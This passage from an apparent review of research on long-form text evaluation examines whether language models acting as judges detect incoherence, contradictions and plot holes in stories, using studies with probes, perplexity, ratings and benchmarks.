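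| Share met | 100% | 60% | 30% | 12% |

The number met stays flat after 100 sections, as it roughly did in the real data, and the share falls smoothly. Neither row shows that the model stopped abruptly at the same place every time. A model that kept writing but gradually lost track of its themes could produce similar figures.

Zierstek and colleagues score each chapter by position, which is closer to what is needed to find a breakdown, but averaging over books can hide one. If ten books each scored 65 per cent until they collapsed to 20, and one more book collapsed every two chapters, the average would fall by 4.5 points every two chapters even though no single book declined steadily. Their model does eventually fall into repetition, so some of its gradual decline could come from averaging sudden collapses. Separate curves for individual books would show whether it does.

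WSE-bench records the step at which each story first goes wrong, so averaging is less of a problem. But it counts only the first contradiction, so a story with one slip at step 6 gets the same consistency score as one that stops making sense from that step on.

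## Whether language models notice incoherence when they act as judges

Much of the evidence on long texts in the preceding sections comes from LLM judges, so it depends on whether a model can tell when a text has stopped making sense. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method that psychologists developed for human readers.

### The paired-story method

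Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien used the method in 1993. Each reader sees one of two versions of a short story. In the first, Mary is a health nut who has been a strict vegetarian for ten years. In the second, she has never worried about her diet. The rest of the story is the same in both, and in it Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries, which makes sense only in the second version.

The cheeseburger sentence never changes, so any difference in how readers respond to it must come from the earlier description. Albrecht and O'Brien found that readers slow down at a conflicting sentence even when it follows smoothly from the sentences just before it. Readers evidently check new information against what they read some time ago.

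Paired stories are also useful for testing language models as judges. Texts that differ in coherence usually differ in topic, length or style too, and a judge might be responding to any of these. Pairing the stories removes most of those differences.

De Langis and colleagues took 18 pairs from a 2024 reading study by Rizzella and O'Brien and wrote seven more with help from Claude and comments from psychologists. They gave the 25 pairs to six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Two of them, Qwen3 8B and a Llama 8B model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, write out their reasoning before they answer. The team collected ratings with 30 versions of the prompt (three wordings, each in ten layouts) so that no result would depend on one phrasing.

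### Signals inside the models

The team first measured the perplexity of the target sentence, such as the one about the cheeseburger, given everything before it. The sentence was less predictable for all six models in the incoherent version. Perplexity works here because it is measured over a single sentence rather than a whole document.

The second measure is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a model's layer produces for a token. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to choose between two labels. The researchers trained probes to separate coherent from incoherent stories, using the numbers at the end of the target sentence or at the end of the story. They kept both stories in each pair in the same set, either training or test, so a probe could not succeed by memorising a plot.

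The table shows how often each method separated the two kinds of story correctly. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Model | Probe at target sentence | Probe at end of story | Perplexity of target sentence | Model's own coherence rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 66.7% | 88.0% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2% | 81.7% | 88.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0% | 68.3% | 68.9% | 72.0% |
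| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8% | 81.7% | 83.0% | 70.7% |
| Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0% | 60.0% | 84.5% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.2% | 62.5% | 77.2% | 73.7% |

The probes are accurate at the target sentence and much less accurate by the end of the story. The models may lose the information as they process later text, or it may remain at the earlier sentence, where a model can still access it but a probe at the last token would miss it. With only 50 stories, guessing could also produce accuracies of 60.0 and 62.5 per cent.

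The probes had two advantages over the ratings. They were trained on labelled examples, and the researchers chose where to apply them, while a judge has to find the problem in the whole story. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. The gap between the columns is therefore weak evidence that a model "knows" a story is incoherent and fails to say so.

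### The ratings

Each model rated the coherence of every story from 1 to 7. The last column recalculates the gap from the two averages.

| Model | Coherent stories | Incoherent stories | Published gap | Gap between the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.26 | 6.03 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.47 | 4.61 | 1.66 | 1.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.63 | 6.61 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.21 | 5.53 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
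| Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1 | 6.17 | 5.97 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.17 | 5.00 | 1.18 | 1.17 |

Llama 3.1 70B best separated the coherent and incoherent versions of the stories, with a published gap of 1.66 points between their average ratings. Four of the six models had gaps of less than one point. Even Llama 3.1 70B gave the incoherent stories an average above 4, the midpoint of the scale. For both Llama 3.1 models, the published gap differs by 0.2 from the gap calculated from the published averages, which is too much for rounding to explain. Missing answers might explain it if the team calculated the gaps using only cases with both ratings. Either way, the 8B model rated the two versions almost the same.

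Asking the models a true-or-false question about whether a story was coherent did not help. Asking them to rate its quality worked worse, with a gap of at most 0.39 points between coherent and incoherent stories. A judge that rates only quality may therefore barely lower a story's score for a broken plot.

De Langis and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not solve the problem, but their evidence is mixed. Qwen3 8B had the second-largest gap, much larger than that of Qwen2.5 7B, although the two models differ in more than reasoning. The other reasoning model did little better than the ordinary Llama 8B. Reasoning also produced false alarms, such as when Qwen3 8B flagged as odd that a character exercises before and after his walks.

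The study compares the models with people's reading times, not people's ratings. Some readers might also give Mary's story a 5, reasoning that one strange order does not ruin it. Without human ratings, we can't say how large the gap should be.

### Traits, settings and human readers

In 15 of the incoherent stories, a character acts against an established trait, as when Kim, who loves dogs, hides from one in fear. In the other ten, an event conflicts with the setting, as when a family on holiday in the desert gets caught in a rainstorm.

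The models were more sensitive to conflicts with the setting. These conflicts raised perplexity more, and the probes were generally more accurate on them. De Langis and colleagues suggest that a model can learn from its training that deserts are dry, but can learn only from the story that Kim loves dogs. If that is right, these models would be least reliable on the facts an author makes up, which matter most in a novel.

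The team reports that human readers show no such difference. People took an average of 1,968 milliseconds to read the target sentence in stories about settings and 1,914 in stories about traits, and the gap was not significant. But the relevant question is whether a conflict slows readers down more in one type of story than in the other, and the team had too little data to test that. The invented figures below have the same averages.

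| Type of story | No conflict | Conflict | Average | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | 1,800 ms | 2,136 ms | 1,968 ms | 336 ms |
| Trait | 1,900 ms | 1,928 ms | 1,914 ms | 28 ms |

In this example readers would be far more sensitive to settings, just as the models are. The published averages cannot rule that out.

### Unexpected but coherent

A good story often contains surprises, so a judge has to tell a surprise from a contradiction. To test this, the team used a third version of each story, which explains the conflict away. In Mary's case, her friend Joan overheard people talking about a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. The cheeseburger then surprises Joan but is consistent with the facts.

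| Probe separates | Range over the six models |
|---|---|
| Incoherent from coherent | 80–92% |
| Incoherent from explained | 41–64% |
| Coherent from explained | 43–54% |

Even at each model's best layer, the probes could hardly tell an explained story from an incoherent one. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may be responding to how expected an event is rather than to whether it fits the story.

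The last row complicates that reading. If the probes had detected surprise, they should have separated the explained stories from the coherent ones, where the cheeseburger is unsurprising, but they did not. The explained stories may fall between the other two kinds, too close to each for a probe trained on so few examples to tell them apart.

### Stories stitched from fragments

Cruder incoherence is easier for a judge to notice. In *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*, the source of the Frankentext stories mentioned earlier, Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,500 random paragraphs from books. Each model had to write a story of about 500 words, copying 90 per cent of the text word for word from those paragraphs, and could then edit its draft up to three times to remove contradictions and other faults.

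GPT-4.1 judged whether each story was coherent, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated its plot, creativity, development and language from 1 to 7. The table compares the stitched stories with stories that the same models wrote freely.

| Writer | Stitched stories judged coherent | Quality, stitched | Quality, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 3.99 | 3.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 4.21 | 3.18 |
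| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% | 4.66 | 4.13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 4.02 | 3.22 |
| GPT-5 | 42% | 5.88 | 4.20 |

GPT-4.1 judged every ordinary story coherent. Three hired readers judged 71 per cent of 30 stitched stories coherent, which is within the range of GPT-4.1's figures for such stories. GPT-4.1 therefore reacts when a text is made of pieces that don't belong together. Its perfect score for the ordinary stories is little evidence of whether it notices subtler faults, because nobody had planted any.

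GPT-5's stitched stories scored highest on quality, although GPT-4.1 judged more than half of them incoherent. The quality scores need not be wrong, since the two judges were asked different questions and human readers also preferred a set of Gemini's stitched stories to its ordinary ones. But the scores cannot replace a check on coherence. In a further control, Pham and colleagues strung random word sequences together with nothing to connect them, and this text scored only about one point below the stitched stories on quality.

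The study also measured the average distance in meaning between neighbouring sentences, which is similar to the average jump in the theme measure. This distance had almost no correlation with GPT-4.1's verdicts (−0.08).

### Giving the judge the links

Liu and Strube asked Llama 3.1 8B to label the coherence of texts as low, medium or high. One text was a real supermarket review that wanders from bad-tempered old men to trolley parking, savings and the price of vegetables. Experts had rated its coherence low, but the model, given only the text, labelled it high and explained that the points were clear and easy to follow.

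The researchers then used programs to find the links between sentences and listed them in the prompt. For example, the list might show that the first sentence gives the cause of the second, that the second and third are unrelated, or that the seventh and tenth mention the same thing.

| What the model received | Label for the review |
|---|---|
| Text only | High |
| Text and shared people or things | Low |
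| Text and discourse relations | Medium |
| Text and both kinds of link | Low |

When given a list of the things that sentences shared, the model chose the right label for a doubtful reason. It identified two linked sentences as discussing different matters and counted the link against the text. In Liu and Strube's other printed example, an email that drifts from a hoax to a share price and a wedding, the model counted the same kind of link in the text's favour.

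The links raised the model's accuracy from about 42 to 47 per cent over the whole collection of posts, emails and reviews, where random guessing would score 33, and from 51 to 57 per cent on student essays. Even with the links, the model mislabelled about half the texts. Training the same model on labelled examples, without the links, brought its accuracy on the posts, emails and reviews to 59 per cent. Examples of what human raters mean by "low" therefore helped the model much more than the links did.

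### Planted plot holes

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, used longer stories and stronger models. To create a plot hole, their program picks a fact from the first act of a published story, rewrites the story as if that fact were false, and joins the original first act to the rewritten later acts. At least three people checked each candidate in the main set, which has 207 stories with a plot hole and 207 without, averaging 731 words. A second set has 200 stories averaging 2,703 words.

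The researchers asked models whether a story had a plot hole and, if so, which sentences contained the error and which earlier sentences they contradicted. A model earned credit on the second task if it correctly found no error, or if it found one and pointed to at least one correct sentence. Always answering "no error" scores about 0.50 on both tasks.

| Judge | Short stories, verdict | Short stories, location | Long stories, verdict | Long stories, location |
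|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| o1 (medium effort) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| English undergraduates | 0.76 | 0.68 | – | – |

(The GPT-4o figures are for a prompt that asked it to reason step by step.)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the undergraduates on the short stories. On the long ones, most models were close to guessing.

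Subtracting the location score from the verdict score gives the share of stories where a model correctly reported a plot hole but pointed to the wrong place, which a test of verdicts alone would count as a success. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that share was 9 per cent of the short stories and 21 per cent of the long ones. Only about half the long stories had a plot hole, so the model made this error in more than four in ten of the long stories that had one.

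The undergraduates and the models also made different kinds of mistakes. The undergraduates mostly overlooked details, so they had higher precision and lower recall than the best models. The models reported contradictions that weren't there, such as a character's bluff or a fairy-tale creature. The best checker flagged 14 per cent of the original short stories. Some of those flags may be real slips on the writer's part, but a similar rate should be expected for text that no model has changed.

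All of these judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones do much better on at least one version of the task.

### Stronger judges and longer texts

Wan and Chen planted pairs of contradictory statements in stories of 10,000 words as part of a larger test on stories of up to 100,000 words. The second statement came near the end of the story, and the first came up to about 101,000 words earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported 119 of the 120 contradictions in the right category, and the distance between the statements made no difference.

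A weaker judge had found 93 per cent at 10,000 to 20,000 words but only 53 per cent at 50,000 to 100,000. Like the judges in the plot-hole test, it did worse on longer texts, so this limit appears to come from particular models and not from the method.

The contradictions were all obvious, and the judge also raised false alarms. The researchers inserted 24 pairs of mutually consistent statements, and the judge reported six of these pairs as the kind of contradiction under test. None of the six came from the shortest stories.

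The number of reported errors also grows more slowly than the stories do. In complete stories by an early version of the researchers' system, the same judge reported an average of 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000, so the count rose only two and a half times while length rose fivefold. The researchers therefore asked the judge to report only contradictions whose later passage falls in roughly the last 10,000 words, while still checking against everything before it. This way, the amount the judge has to list stays constant as the story grows.

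### One score or two quotations

A single score is attractive because it takes one question and gives one number. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker, 2026) compared such scores with human ratings. Models filled gaps of one to three sentences in short texts, and GPT-4.1 mini rated the results from 1 to 5 on five scales. Two researchers rated 300 of them on the same scales.

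The two people agreed well on whether a passage connected smoothly with its surroundings (kappa of 0.72). They agreed less (0.49) on narrative consistency, which covers timeline, characters, tone and causes. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.60 with one person's and 0.56 with the other's, averaged over the five scales. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people almost as well as people agree with each other, but they compare a kappa with a rank correlation, which are on different scales. The figures support a moderate relationship between the judge's ratings and people's, on texts far shorter than a chapter.

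Wan and Chen provide a useful comparison for longer texts because they used the same judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both to score the writing and to list contradictions with quotations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the stories in two ways, either rewriting a summary of the story after each chapter or keeping a structured record of characters, events and unfinished plot lines.

| Story length | Contradictions per 10,000 words, summary | Contradictions per 10,000 words, record | Quality out of 10, summary | Quality out of 10, record |
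|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 9.17 | 6.39 | 8.95 | 9.00 |
| 20,000 words | 10.92 | 8.35 | 8.99 | 9.14 |
| 50,000 words | 11.46 | 8.91 | 9.03 | 9.24 |
| 100,000 words | 11.82 | 7.24 | 8.96 | 9.20 |

The record cut reported contradictions by between 22 and 39 per cent, while the quality score rose by at most 0.24 points. The score does drop for much worse writing, as with another system, DOME, which had 16.8 contradictions per 10,000 words and scored 4.87. Among competent stories, though, scores cluster near the top.

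The quality score also covers more than coherence. The judge first writes five criteria for each prompt, such as whether a story consists only of dialogue, as the prompt required. A model that follows the prompt can score well even if it gets several birth dates wrong. Long texts make this worse. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that mistake length, tidy structure and background knowledge for actually answering the question. The evaluators that preferred models' essays to people's may have had a similar weakness.

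A person can check the passages a judge quotes, as in ConStory-Bench, but can't confirm a score such as 4.61. In one story that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote from a rolling summary, Dr Vale says in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961, but chapter 38 gives her date of birth as 6 February 1963. Anyone can confirm this conflict in a few seconds.

Checking the quotations measures only precision, though. For *From Personas to Plot* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini marked errors in stories of 20 and 100 pages and scored the stories against a rubric. The researchers read the relevant part of the story without knowing which system had written it or which judge had marked it, and they generally agreed with the judges. This check did not measure recall, and ConStory-Bench's checker missed 45 per cent of its planted errors.

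Two quotations can also mislead without the text between them. In the explained version of Mary's story, a judge could quote the passages about the strict vegetarian and the cheeseburger and be wrong to call them a contradiction, because Joan's mistake explains both. Ahuja and colleagues tried a program that compared sentences two at a time without the rest of the story, and it scored 0.04 on the location task. The instructions should therefore also have the judge check whether anything in the text reconciles the two passages. WSE-bench includes this condition in its definition of a contradiction.

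A judge can report a contradiction by quoting both passages, such as the two claims about the road in the ferry essay. Some other faults, such as that essay's drift to cameras, don't contradict anything in the text. To report the drift, the judge would need to quote the first paragraph that is no longer relevant to the essay's subject.
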